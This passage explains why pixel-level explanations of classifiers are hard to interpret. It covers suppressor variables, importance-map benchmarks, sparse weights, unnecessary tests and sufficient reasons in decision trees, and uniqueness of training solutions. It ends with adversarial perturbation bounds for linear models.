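Suppressors also occur in data other than images. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model gives age a weight to correct the reading. They suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs.

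MNIST has no lighting to correct for. Pen thickness might act as a partial suppressor, since a thick stroke brightens pixels in every digit. But the template for 0 still has a recognizable ring, so such effects don't destroy it.

### Testing importance maps on images with known signals

Researchers can count how often a method highlights the wrong pixels only if they know which ones are right, so they make the images themselves. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected two blobs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners. Nothing in the right half of the image depended on the class, so any importance a method assigned there was a mistake.

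With the strongest signal, the linear classifiers were almost always right, yet their weights marked the upper right corner as well as the left side. Most of the explanation methods in the study also wrongly marked that corner. These methods produce an importance map, which gives every pixel a score. Wilming and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the pixels with a signal from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model around one image, levelled off at about 0.6. So did two methods that shuffle a pixel's values among the images and measure how much worse the classifier gets. The activation pattern came close to 1.

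Shuffling doesn't help, as the two-pixel example shows. Shuffling the values of pixel 2 among the four images lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100 to 75 percent on average, so pixel 2 is rated as important. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out formulas for a similar case with two inputs and correlated noise. LIME, shuffling, integrated gradients (which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one) and the usual form of SHAP (which divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory) all assign the suppressor some importance. The activation pattern and a few other methods that use the statistics of the training data assign it exactly zero.

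These results depend on both studies' requirement that an important input be statistically related to the class. A method meant to find whatever the classifier depends on will fail that test even when it works as intended. The strength of the disturbance in the benchmark was also a design choice, and the benchmark paper concedes that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in real applications.

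The T and L images are a harder test. Clark and colleagues made 40,000 images for each combination of task and background and tested 16 explanation methods. One background was blurred noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. The pixels around a shape reveal roughly how bright the background is underneath it, which makes them suppressors. With the shapes in fixed places, the linear classifier got 89.7 percent right on plain noise and 100 percent on blurred noise, even though the shapes were fainter on the blurred noise, presumably because it could subtract the background.

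The importance maps mostly got worse on the blurred background. When the shapes could move and turn, a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, marked the right pixels more accurately than nearly all of the 16 methods.

Researchers have tried to repair the maps in two ways. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) changed the data by whitening it in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. Whitening replaces the pixels with mixtures of pixels that don't vary together, so a suppressor has nothing to cancel. On small versions of the T and L images, three of five whitening procedures raised the maps' average quality on blurred noise almost to the level for plain noise, though the benefit varied a lot between explanation methods. Whitening has a serious drawback for a pixel model, because each weight then applies to a mixture of many pixels and the model's steps no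 longer refer to single brightness values.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen changed the explanation instead. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one image, as LIME does, and then computes an activation pattern from training images that resemble it. In the two harder tasks with the T and L images, PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods, although edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on blurred noise.

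Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the methods on brain scans to which other researchers had added artificial lesions, and there the ranking of the methods depended on how the maps were scored. On a measure of how far a map's importance lies from the lesions, where 0 is perfect, PatternLocal scored 0.166 and integrated gradients 0.101. When they counted only the regions that a method rated above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best, at 0.102, and the next best method scored 0.158. Even then, 83 percent of the importance in PatternLocal's maps lay outside the lesions, against 54 percent for integrated gradients, whose results varied enormously from scan to scan. Part of PatternLocal's error comes from its coarse regions, which don't follow the outlines of the lesions.

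Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned PatternLocal's settings on images where they knew the right answer, an advantage that ordinary users lack. They add that the method assumes the images line up with one another, as medical scans do but casual photographs often don't. A weight picture needs the same alignment to look like a digit.

### What a sparse model does with neighbouring pixels

A stroke in an MNIST digit is usually several pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels have similar values and a sparse model needs only some of them. Which of two neighbours the model uses can be nearly arbitrary.

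In a simple example, the brightness values of two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.98. Both are rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two classes, which are equally common, are coded as +1 and −1. In one sample of training images, pixel 1 has a correlation of 0.80 with the class and pixel 2 has a correlation of 0.79. Training minimises half the average squared difference between the score and the class, plus a lasso (L1) penalty of 0.4 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

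The penalty is 0.4 per unit of weight, so a weight grows only while it reduces the error at a rate above 0.4. At the start, weight on pixel 1 reduces the error at a rate of 0.80 and weight on pixel 2 at a rate of 0.79. Each unit of weight on pixel 1 lowers pixel 1's rate by 1. It also lowers pixel 2's rate by 0.98, because the two pixels supply nearly the same information. When the weight on pixel 1 reaches 0.40, its rate has fallen to 0.4 and the weight stops growing. The rate for pixel 2 is then 0.79 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.398, just below 0.4, so pixel 2 gets a weight of exactly zero.

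In another sample the two correlations may be the other way round. With 100 images, chance can easily produce a difference of 0.01.

| Training sample | Correlation with class (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Weights with L1 penalty | Weights with penalty on squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.40, 0 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Second | 0.79, 0.80 | 0, 0.40 | 0.32, 0.35 |

The two sparse models have scores with a correlation of 0.98, so they will agree on nearly every image. Their weights have nothing in common. A reader of the first would conclude that pixel 1 matters and pixel 2 doesn't, and a reader of the second would conclude the opposite. The last column shows what happens with a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights, which spreads the weight over both pixels and changes little between samples. (If the pixels were exact copies, any way of dividing the 0.40 between them would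 be equally good under the L1 penalty, and the result would depend on the training program.)

In a picture of sparse weights, the ring for 0 would therefore break up into scattered dots, and another training sample might move many of the dots by a pixel. A reader can conclude that the model ignores the pixels between the dots, but not that those pixels are less typical of a 0. Sparsity doesn't remove suppressors either. In the earlier example, a model has to keep both pixels to be right every time. Haufe and colleagues accept that a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate, but point out that any of them may still be a suppressor.

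### Influence on the output and relation to the class

A defender of linear models can reply that the weights are meant to describe the model, not the digits, and that they do so exactly. In the two-pixel classifier, brightening pixel 2 by 1 lowers the score by 1 for every image. Covering pixel 2 lowers the classifier's accuracy, which shows that the pixel matters.

Importance maps for neural networks don't always show whether a network relies on a feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a pale watermark to some of the photographs. In one training set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark, and networks trained on it relied on the watermark enough to do clearly worse when it stopped being a clue. In another set, half of each class had the watermark, so it was useless as a clue.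 Five explanation methods could barely distinguish the two kinds of network. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in the importance of the watermarked area, while its presence in the test photograph explained 45 to 67 percent. With a linear classifier, a reader could look up the weights in that area.

A pixel's weight shows whether the pixel influences the output, not whether it is related to the class. The background pixel influences the output even though it is unrelated to the class. The L1 penalty dropped the neighbour, which is related to the class, so that pixel has no influence on the output.

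An activation pattern answers the second question but can mislead anyone who asks the first. The sparse model uses only pixel 1 and would give the same score if pixel 2 were missing, yet its pattern is 0.40 for pixel 1 and 0.392 for pixel 2. In the two-pixel classifier, the pattern is zero for the background pixel, so an engineer might leave that pixel out, which would reduce accuracy by a quarter.

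A pixel's influence on the score also depends on whether it changes alone or with the other pixel. Take the first image in the earlier table, with pixel values of 70 and 50 and a score of 20. If the background gets brighter by 50, the pixels change to 120 and 100, and the score is still 20. If someone changes only pixel 2 to 100 in the image file, the score falls to −30 and the label changes to B. No image in the table looks like the edited one. A reader can correctly predict the effect of the edit from the weight of −1, which matters to someone worried about tampering or a faulty sensor. To predict how the classifier responds to lighting, a reader needs both weights and has to know that the pixels brighten together.

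The clerk's products have a similar weakness. MNIST stores black as 0, so a pixel in the empty centre of a 0 contributes nothing to the score, even if its weight is −0.02 and the emptiness is a good sign that the digit is a 0. If the file instead stored black as 255 and white as 0, flipping the sign of every weight and adjusting the constants would give a classifier with exactly the same scores, but the product for that pixel would be 255 × 0.02 = 5.1. A list of the largest products therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice about how to store brightness. When Clark, Oliveira and colleagues reversed the brightness code in their photographs and repeated the experiment, three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it was missing. One of the three did so only for networks that had seen the watermark in training.

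A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know about influence, and Wilming and colleagues agree that influence is useful for finding faults in a model. But they believe most people who see a highlighted input assume it is related to the class. They didn't test this on readers, but the MNIST pictures make it plausible. Someone who looks at the blue ring and thinks "zeros have ink here" has mistaken a fact about the model for a fact about zeros, although the conclusion is mostly right for centred digits on a black background.

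But it is too strict to require every important pixel to be related to the class by itself. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which uses cause and effect to measure importance, notes that inputs can together carry information that none carries alone. One of the T and L tasks works this way. Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Every pixel in a shape is bright half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is related to the class, but the shapes together determine it. Clark, Wilming and Haufe count these pixels as important because of how they constructed the images.

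The background pixel in the two-pixel example is also unrelated to the class by itself but useful in combination. The difference is in how the images were produced, since the class determines how bright the shapes are but doesn't affect the background. A reader may not be able to tell this from the weights or even the pixel values. Haufe and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing something about how its training data were produced.

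Everyone has this knowledge for MNIST, because people know how digits look. That knowledge helps less when objects move around the frame. When the T and the L can appear anywhere, their average images are nearly identical, so a linear classifier's activation pattern would be as blank as its template.

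## What a path through a tree of pixel tests tells a reader

An image's path through a decision tree is a short list of facts about that image, such as that one pixel is bright and another is dark, whereas a linear pixel model has hundreds of products. Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, wrote in 2001 that "trees rate an A+" on interpretability. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes the remark to show that the belief that trees are interpretable goes back more than two decades. A path of pixel tests deserves that grade only if the tests mean something to a reader and the label depends on them.

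### How training chooses the pixels

A program that trains a tree starts with all the training images in one group. It tries every test on a single pixel, such as whether the pixel at row 14, column 14 is brighter than 127, and checks how well each test separates the classes. MNIST images have 784 pixels, each with 255 possible cut-offs, so there are 199,920 tests to try. The program uses the best test to split the images into two groups, then repeats the search within each group. It stops when a group contains only one class or the tree reaches a size limit.

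CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the classes. The impurity is 0 if all the images belong to one class and 0.5 if two classes are equally common. Suppose a group contains 50 zeros and 50 ones, and the program compares two tests:

| Test | Bright | Dark | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel in the centre | 45 ones, 5 zeros | 5 ones, 45 zeros | 0.18 |
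| Pixel on the left of the ring | 30 zeros | 50 ones, 20 zeros | 0.29 |

With the centre pixel, each new group is 90 percent one digit, so its impurity is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. With the other pixel, the bright group is pure, but the dark group has an impurity of 0.41 and contains 70 of the 100 images, which makes the average 0.29. The program compares only the averages, so it picks the centre pixel. A person might prefer the other pixel, because all the images that are bright there show the same digit.

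Further down the tree, the program chooses each test using only the images that reached that point. The tenth test on a path may be there only to separate twelve 4s from nine 9s that had the same results on the first nine tests, so nobody can tell its purpose without knowing everything above it. The choice between two neighbouring pixels can be due to chance, as it was in the sparse linear models, but it has wider effects in a tree because a different first test sends different images to every later one.

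Suppose a path to the label 0 tests three pixels in row 14, requiring the one in column 14 to be dark and those in columns 8 and 20 to be bright. A reader who knows how digits look can make sense of this, because a horizontal cut through a ring crosses ink, then a gap, then ink again. But an open-topped 4 passes the same tests if row 14 crosses it above the bar, and so do two separate vertical lines, so the path doesn't require a ring. It leaves the other 781 pixels free, and even among pure black-and-white images, the number that follow it has 236 digits.

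This path is also unusually easy to read, because its three pixels lie in one row and the tests have an obvious common purpose. A real path through an MNIST tree has a dozen or more tests, on pixels from all over the image.

Some simple facts about an image can't be expressed as a test on a single pixel. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two inputs, x and y, where the class depends on whether a point lies above or below the line y = x. A tree can learn this, but only by splitting it into many if-then rules that are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

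For pixels, the same problem arises when the class depends on whether pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2. The correct answer is no for an image with both pixels at 100 and for an image with both at 150. If these two images ended at the same leaf, an image with pixel 1 at 150 and pixel 2 at 100 would end there too, because it gets the same results as the second image on every test of pixel 1 and the same results as the first on every test of pixel 2. But the correct answer for that image is yes. The same argument applies to any two images with equal pixels, so each of the 256 such images needs its own leaf. A linear classifier can do the same job with the weights 1 and −1.

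### A small comparison with named features

A tree could test features that people have words for instead of pixels. An informal experiment in a blog post tried this on MNIST with five features of each image: its average brightness, the brightness of the digit's outline, the number of corners in the outline, and the digit's width and height. A tree of depth 3, which has at most seven tests, classified 33 percent of the training images correctly, and a tree of depth 10 classified around 50 percent. A tree of depth 3 on the raw pixels reached 50 percent on both the training and the test images.

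The blogger could explain tests in the first tree. It labelled an image 1 if the digit was less than 7.5 pixels wide, because a 1 is usually the thinnest digit. Near the bottom, it used the number of corners to tell a 4 from a 7, because a 4 has more. The blogger couldn't say why training had picked the pixels that the pixel tree tested.

The result shows that features with clear names can classify poorly, but not that clear names always reduce accuracy. The five features leave out most of what people look at in a digit, including closed loops and stroke position. A sixth feature, "has a closed loop", would have separated 0, 6, 8 and 9 from most other digits. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so neither small tree could output all ten digits. Only one person, who had built both trees, judged which tests made sense.

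The deeper tree with named features may have up to 1,023 tests, and it did about as well as seven tests on pixels. Each of its tests is easy to understand, but a reader would struggle to say how a thousand of them together recognise a 4.

### Tests that don't affect the label

Even someone who can't interpret the pixels on a path can find out which of the tests matter. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the remaining inputs are. In symbols, a set S of inputs is sufficient for an image v with label c if

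for every image x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

where f(x) is the label that the model gives to x. All 784 pixel values together are always sufficient, so the interesting reasons are the minimal ones, from which nobody can remove a value without losing the guarantee. Logicians know them as prime implicants, and many papers use the name abductive explanations. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) dates the field that studies them in machine learning to 2018 and 2019.

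Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) work through a three-input example in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. The tree, which they adapted from a textbook, predicts whether a user will read or skip a message:

1. If the message is long, the user skips it. If it is short, go to test 2.
2. If it starts a new thread, the user reads it. If it is a follow-up, go to test 3.
3. If the user knows the author, the user reads it. Otherwise the user skips it.

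A short follow-up from a known author passes through all three tests, and the prediction is "reads". The second test makes no difference here, because if the message had started a new thread, the prediction would have been "reads" straight away. Being short and having a known author is therefore a sufficient reason for the prediction. It is also minimal, since the user would skip a long message or a follow-up from a stranger.

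A systematic way to find such reasons is to list every path to the other label and make sure the reason contradicts each one. Two paths lead to "skips". One requires a long message, and the other requires a short follow-up from an unknown author. The message contradicts the first only by being short and the second only by having a known author, so the reason needs exactly these two facts.

The clerk who runs a tree by hand would not notice any of this, because the evidence is on branches the message never reached. A single path through a tree with 900 leaves does not show which tests were unnecessary.

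Rearranging the tree doesn't solve the problem. If the second test checks the author and the third checks the thread, the path for the short follow-up from a known author has only the two tests it needs. But a short message from an unknown author that starts a new thread goes through all three, and the author test is unnecessary because the user reads every short message that starts a thread. Both trees make the same predictions and have the same sufficient reasons. They differ only in which messages get an unnecessary test, so a path partly reflects the order in which training happened to arrange the tests.

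Izza and colleagues proved that the number of unnecessary tests on a path has no upper limit. Their proof is easy to adapt to pixels. Suppose a tree has to tell a completely black image from one with at least one white pixel. Each time it finds a black pixel, it must test another. If the only white pixel in an MNIST-sized image is the last one tested, the path has 784 tests, even though that pixel alone guarantees the label. Changing the order of the tests only changes which image has this long path.

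To find out how often this happens, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with at most 58 inputs each. With Interpretable AI, a commercial program designed to produce readable trees, an average of 32.1 percent of the paths contained at least one unnecessary test. With ITI, an older program, the average was 46.9 percent. One path in a tree for thyroid data had 40 tests where five or six were enough. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one had at least one path with an unnecessary test.

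But the averages are a poor guide to any particular tree. The Interpretable AI tree for digits recorded as pen positions had 61 paths and no unnecessary tests. Removing unnecessary tests is also fast, taking 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree on average.

### Do trees need explaining?

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees need explaining like other models and shouldn't be treated as their own explanations. They worry, for example, that unnecessary conditions on a path could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. They assume that an interpretable model is one whose explanations are short.

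In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) concedes that an unnecessary test doesn't make an explanation wrong, but thinks it draws attention to inputs that don't matter and takes up some of people's limited short-term memory. Marques-Silva gives two answers to the objection that this hardly matters in a small tree. The first is that anyone who accepts unnecessary inputs might as well accept a list of all the inputs as an explanation, and the second is that people do use large, deep trees. The first answer is weak, because reading three tests instead of two takes a few more seconds, while reading 784 pixel values is hopeless. The second is better, and MNIST trees are an example of such large, deep trees.

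One of their examples shows how much a shorter reason can help when the inputs mean something. A program designed to find small, accurate trees produced one that predicts from a finished game of tic-tac-toe whether X has won, and it was right 83 percent of the time. On one path, the tree tests the centre and all four corners, finds X only in the two right-hand corners, and predicts that X has won. Those two corners are a sufficient reason for the prediction, whatever is on the rest of the board. Anyone who knows the game can see the mistake, because X also needs the square between them. The full path contains the same mistake, but three irrelevant squares make it harder to spot.

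A tic-tac-toe board is a grid of nine squares, so this tree works much like a tree of pixel tests. But anyone who knows the rules of the game understands how a cross in the top right corner can help a player. There are no such rules for interpreting a pixel, so shorter lists probably help less with handwritten digits.

### The smallest reasons for handwritten digits

In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) measured how short such lists can get for MNIST. They converted the images to pure black and white with a cut-off of 128 and trained trees to decide whether an image shows a 1. For each tree, they found the smallest sufficient reasons for ten images with the answer yes and ten with the answer no. Finding the smallest reason can be much harder than finding a minimal one, but their program took less than three seconds per image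 on average.

| Leaves | Accuracy | Pixels in smallest reason for "yes" | Pixels in smallest reason for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 17.0 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 99.1% | 19.0 | 4.3 |
| 300 | 99.3% | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| 400 | 99.3% | 32.1 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 43.6 | 5.8 |

They tested 17 tree sizes, and the average for a "no" answer ranged from 3.1 to 6.8 pixels. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only about 11 percent of MNIST images show a 1, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 89 percent of the time.

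Going from 100 to 500 leaves reduced the errors from 12 to 7 per 1,000 images, but made the smallest reason for a "yes" two and a half times as long. Between 300 and 500 leaves, accuracy stayed at 99.3 percent while the reason grew by 12 pixels. More leaves usually mean more paths to the opposite answer, and the reason has to rule out all of them. A "no" probably needs a shorter reason because ink in a few places where a 1 never has any is enough to rule out a 1, whereas a "yes" has to rule out nine other digits.

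The reasons are long partly because of how Arenas and colleagues grew their trees. The tests on a path are enough to guarantee its label, so the smallest reason can't be longer than the path. In the tree with 500 leaves, the images classified as yes must therefore have gone through an average of at least about 44 tests. A perfectly balanced tree of that size would need only nine tests per path. The ten-digit CART trees of Zharmagambetov and colleagues had much shorter paths, so their smallest reasons would be much shorter too.

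Another cause is the strictness of the guarantee, which has to hold for every way of filling in the other pixels, including random specks that nobody would write. Arenas and colleagues studied a weaker version, in which the label has to stay the same for a chosen share of the possible fillings. They tried it on images of 5 by 5 pixels that showed a tall or a wide rectangle. For an error-free tree with 50 leaves, the smallest reason for "tall" had an average of 8.3 of the 25 pixels under the strict guarantee, 7 when 90 percent of the fillings had to give the same label, and 2.7 when 60 percent was enough.

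The weaker version makes the reasons shorter, but it counts every way of filling in the other pixels equally, and nearly all of the resulting images look like static. For a tree with 20 leaves and a requirement of 60 percent, the smallest reason contained no pixels, because the tree labeled at least 60 percent of all possible images "tall". A reader would rather know how often the label stays the same among images of real rectangles.

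The trees for other digits were larger, with 1,486 leaves for the 3 and 1,652 for the 9. Arenas and colleagues drew the smallest sufficient reasons for these trees on top of the digits. In these pictures, the tree for 3 wrongly accepted two images and the tree for 9 wrongly accepted three. Each mistake also has a sufficient reason, because a sufficient reason guarantees only what the tree will answer, not that the answer is correct.

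### One reason out of billions

A decision can have several minimal reasons that share no inputs. In the message example, the tree predicts "skips" for a long follow-up from an unknown author after one test, because the message is long. But any follow-up from an unknown author would get the same prediction, even if it were short, and the path doesn't test whether the message is a follow-up or whether its author is unknown. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs trees in which one decision has exactly two minimal reasons, with no input in common.

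In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) report an MNIST image with 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient reasons under a single decision tree. They print two of these reasons, which differ in many pixels, and conclude that finding one reason isn't informative enough. Programs such as the one that Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) describe in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* can list all the reasons for a decision, but reading 482 billion reasons at one per second would take more than 15,000 years.

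Considering only the smallest reasons leaves fewer to choose from, but there can still be many. Audemard and colleagues prefer to summarise the reasons by identifying the inputs that appear in every reason and calculating the share of reasons that include each of the other inputs.

The example with named inputs is a tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. There are two minimal reasons for classifying one plant as a Cattleya: it has fragrant flowers and is sympodial (it grows by adding new side shoots), or it has one or two leaves, has large flowers and is sympodial. Being sympodial is therefore essential, while the other features can stand in for each other, and a botanist could agree or disagree with that. For the digit, the same method produces a heat map of the pixels the tree relies on for this image, but the reader still has to guess how those pixels relate to the digit.

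### What a list of pixels leaves out

The smallest reason for a "yes" from the tree with 100 leaves consists of about 17 pixels, some white and some black, none of which can be dropped. A person would say that a digit is a 1 because it is a single, more or less upright stroke. The white pixels may well lie on that stroke, but a reader who sees them on top of the digit recognises the stroke by looking at the digit. The list doesn't identify a stroke or show why these pixels count while others on the same stroke don't. For a 9, scattered white pixels also can't show that a loop is closed, because the ink could stop anywhere between them.

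The lists are more useful for finding faults. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a neural network that reads digits from 256 pixels and always answers 0 when three particular pixels are white. A reader can see that this is too little evidence without knowing what the three pixels mean, while high accuracy on test images would not reveal the problem.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found something similar in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, still made confident predictions when the researchers masked 95 percent of the image and people could see nothing meaningful in the rest. This result is weaker than Darwiche's because it covers only masked images, not every possible way of filling in the other pixels.

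A reader of a pixel tree can use a sufficient reason to find errors in advance. A "no" from the tree with 100 leaves depends on fewer than four pixels on average. If the reader can draw an ordinary 1 with the same values at those pixels, the tree will reject it. Someone who had seen only the tree's answers could suspect such an error but would have to try the image to be sure.

A "yes" is even easier to exploit. The reader can keep the 17 pixels and make the other 767 white, and the tree will label the resulting white square, with at most 17 black specks, a 1. Any classifier that can decide without using most of the image will accept some absurd pictures. Rejecting the ordinary 1 is the more serious fault, because someone might actually write that 1, while nobody is likely to submit a white square as a digit.

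Even then, the reader learns only which pixels caused the rejection. An engineer could add a test on another pixel so that the tree accepts this 1, but the list doesn't show what would make the tree accept another 1 written slightly further to the left.

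## What can be proved about a pixel model

The guarantee behind a sufficient reason covers every possible image, and a computer can check it because the whole tree is written down. Researchers can prove other facts about pixel models whether or not the pixels mean anything to a reader. Some of these facts concern training, the subject of Lipton's algorithmic transparency, and others concern the finished model.

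### When training has exactly one solution

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* states that training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution. This is true only under certain conditions, and some common ways of training a linear classifier don't meet them.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier outputs "yes" when its score is zero or more. For each training image, let m be the score if the right answer is "yes" and minus the score if it is "no", so that m is positive when the classifier is right. Logistic regression assigns each image a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss.

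This total is a convex function of the weights, which means that the average of two sets of weights has a loss no higher than the average of their two losses. A program that keeps moving downhill on the error surface therefore can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. The loss of a neural network with hidden units is generally not convex.

Even a convex loss can be minimized by more than one set of weights. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weight has no effect on the loss, so any value is equally good. A classifier for the ten digits always has this ambiguity, because adding the same number to a pixel's weight for all ten digits changes neither the predicted labels nor the loss.

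A penalty on the squares of all the weights and constants removes the flat parts. The penalty is strictly convex, which means that the average of two different sets of weights has a penalty below the average of their penalties. Two different sets therefore can't both be best, because their average would be better still. A best set always exists because the penalty rules out very large weights, so the model has exactly one solution, whatever the images are. The always-black pixel gets a weight of zero, and each other pixel's ten weights average to zero.

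Without a penalty, there may be no solution. Training images are separable if some set of weights classifies all of them correctly. A few hundred MNIST images usually are, because there are more weights than images. Doubling the separating weights doubles every m, which lowers every loss. The doubling can be repeated without limit, so no finite set of weights is best.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that in this case gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, makes them grow without limit. Their direction (their sizes relative to one another) approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training images. The remaining distance typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance left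 after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in all.

*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains that a strongly convex loss, whose curvature never falls below some fixed positive amount, has one finite solution, while separable data determine only a direction for the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the direction as the meaningful result. In practice, training stops before the weights reach a limit, so the published weights depend on when it stopped. They also depend on the training method. Soudry and colleagues point out that other methods, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction.

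The L1 penalty behind sparse models is convex but not strictly convex. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, showed that it leads to either one solution or infinitely many. In an example with ten inputs and five observations, two programs found different solutions to the same problem:

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Inputs 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
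| First | −0.893 | 0.620 | 0.375 | 0.497 | 0 |
| Second | −0.893 | 0.869 | 0.624 | 0 | 0 |

Input 4 affects the score in some solutions but not in others. The differences between solutions are limited, because all solutions give the same scores on the training data and no input has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another.

Tibshirani also proved that the solution is unique with probability one if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and that this holds for logistic regression too. Pixels don't meet this condition because they take only 256 values. Two pixels near the edge of the frame may be lit in only one training image, at the same brightness, which makes them identical in the training data. The L1 penalty doesn't determine how to divide the weight between them, and the division affects the model's output on any new image in which only one of them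 is lit. Adding even a tiny penalty on the squared weights makes the solution unique.

A solution is also unique only for a given set of training images. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, each sample had exactly one solution, but the weight moved from one pixel to the other between samples.

### Growing a tree one test at a time

CART repeatedly picks the best single test, a procedure that is easier to explain than gradient descent. With a fixed rule for ties, it always produces the same tree from the same images, but it doesn't guarantee that the tree is good.

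CART chooses each test by considering only the next split, so it can build a larger tree than necessary. Suppose the class depends on whether pixels 1 and 2 match, and the four combinations of black and white are equally common. A tree with three tests can classify every image correctly by checking pixel 1 and then pixel 2 on both branches. But neither pixel alone predicts the class, so testing either one first leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5. If an unrelated pixel 3 agrees with the class in 60 percent of the images, testing it lowers the impurity to 0.48, and CART puts it first. The tree then needs all three tests of pixels 1 and 2 on each side, for a total of seven.

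Finding the smallest tree is a much harder task, which CART doesn't attempt. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) cites a 1976 proof that the task is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. There are about 8 quadrillion ways to fill a tree of three tests from the 199,920 possible tests on MNIST pixels, although a good search program can skip most of them. According to *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), methods like CART have historically struggled to produce small trees, while methods that search for the best tree have struggled with large problems.

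CART's trees can also change abruptly when a single training image changes. In the earlier group of 50 zeros and 50 ones, the centre pixel sorted all but ten images correctly, for an impurity of 0.18. If its neighbour sorts all but eleven correctly, for an impurity of 0.196, then replacing one 1 that is lit only at the centre pixel with a 1 that is lit only at the neighbour swaps the two figures, and the neighbour becomes the first test. Different images then go down each branch, so every later test may change too. A linear classifier with a reasonable penalty on its squared weights would barely change.

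### The same guarantee for scrambled images

None of these facts about training help a reader interpret the result. For example, applying one random rearrangement of the 784 pixel positions to every MNIST image makes the digits look like static. Training a linear classifier with a penalty on the squared weights still has exactly one solution, the old weights in their new positions, and its accuracy is the same as before. But the picture of the weights for 0 no longer shows a ring.

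The guarantee is the same for both classifiers, so it can't be evidence that the weights mean something to a person. Training would reach a unique solution even if someone had assigned the labels by coin toss.

The guarantee is useful for checking a developer's work. Anyone with the same images, labels and penalty can repeat the training and should get the published weights, apart from rounding. A larger difference would show that the developer used different data or settings. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests that the guarantee also gives some confidence in automatic retraining on new data. That confidence is reasonable if it means that training will reach a definite result, but the resulting classifier may still be bad.

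### How far a small change can move the score

Once a linear classifier is finished, a short calculation shows how far small changes to an image can move its score. Let brightness run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose someone changes every pixel by at most e. If dᵢ is the change to pixel i, the score changes by

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₇₈₄d₇₈₄ ≤ e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|)

The change reaches this limit when every pixel with a positive weight gets brighter by e and every pixel with a negative weight gets darker by e. If there are 784 weights and their average size is 0.1, their sizes add up to 78.4. With e = 0.1, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, the limit is 0.1 × 78.4 = 7.84.

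By comparison, turning one pixel from black to white moves the score by 0.1 on average. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel randomly gets brighter or darker by 0.1, the score typically moves by about 0.28, which is 1/28 of the limit. People see small random changes as harmless noise, and for this classifier they usually are. The harmful change is just as faint at every pixel, but its effects add up because they all move the score in the same direction.

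Making the model fully visible makes this kind of attack easier, because the attacker can see from the signs of the weights which pixels to brighten and which to darken. But it also lets the owner calculate the risk. If an image has a score of 3, no change smaller than 3 / 78.4 = 0.038 per pixel, or about 10 brightness levels, can alter its label. For ten digits, the owner does the same calculation with the differences between the winning digit's weights and those of each other digit.

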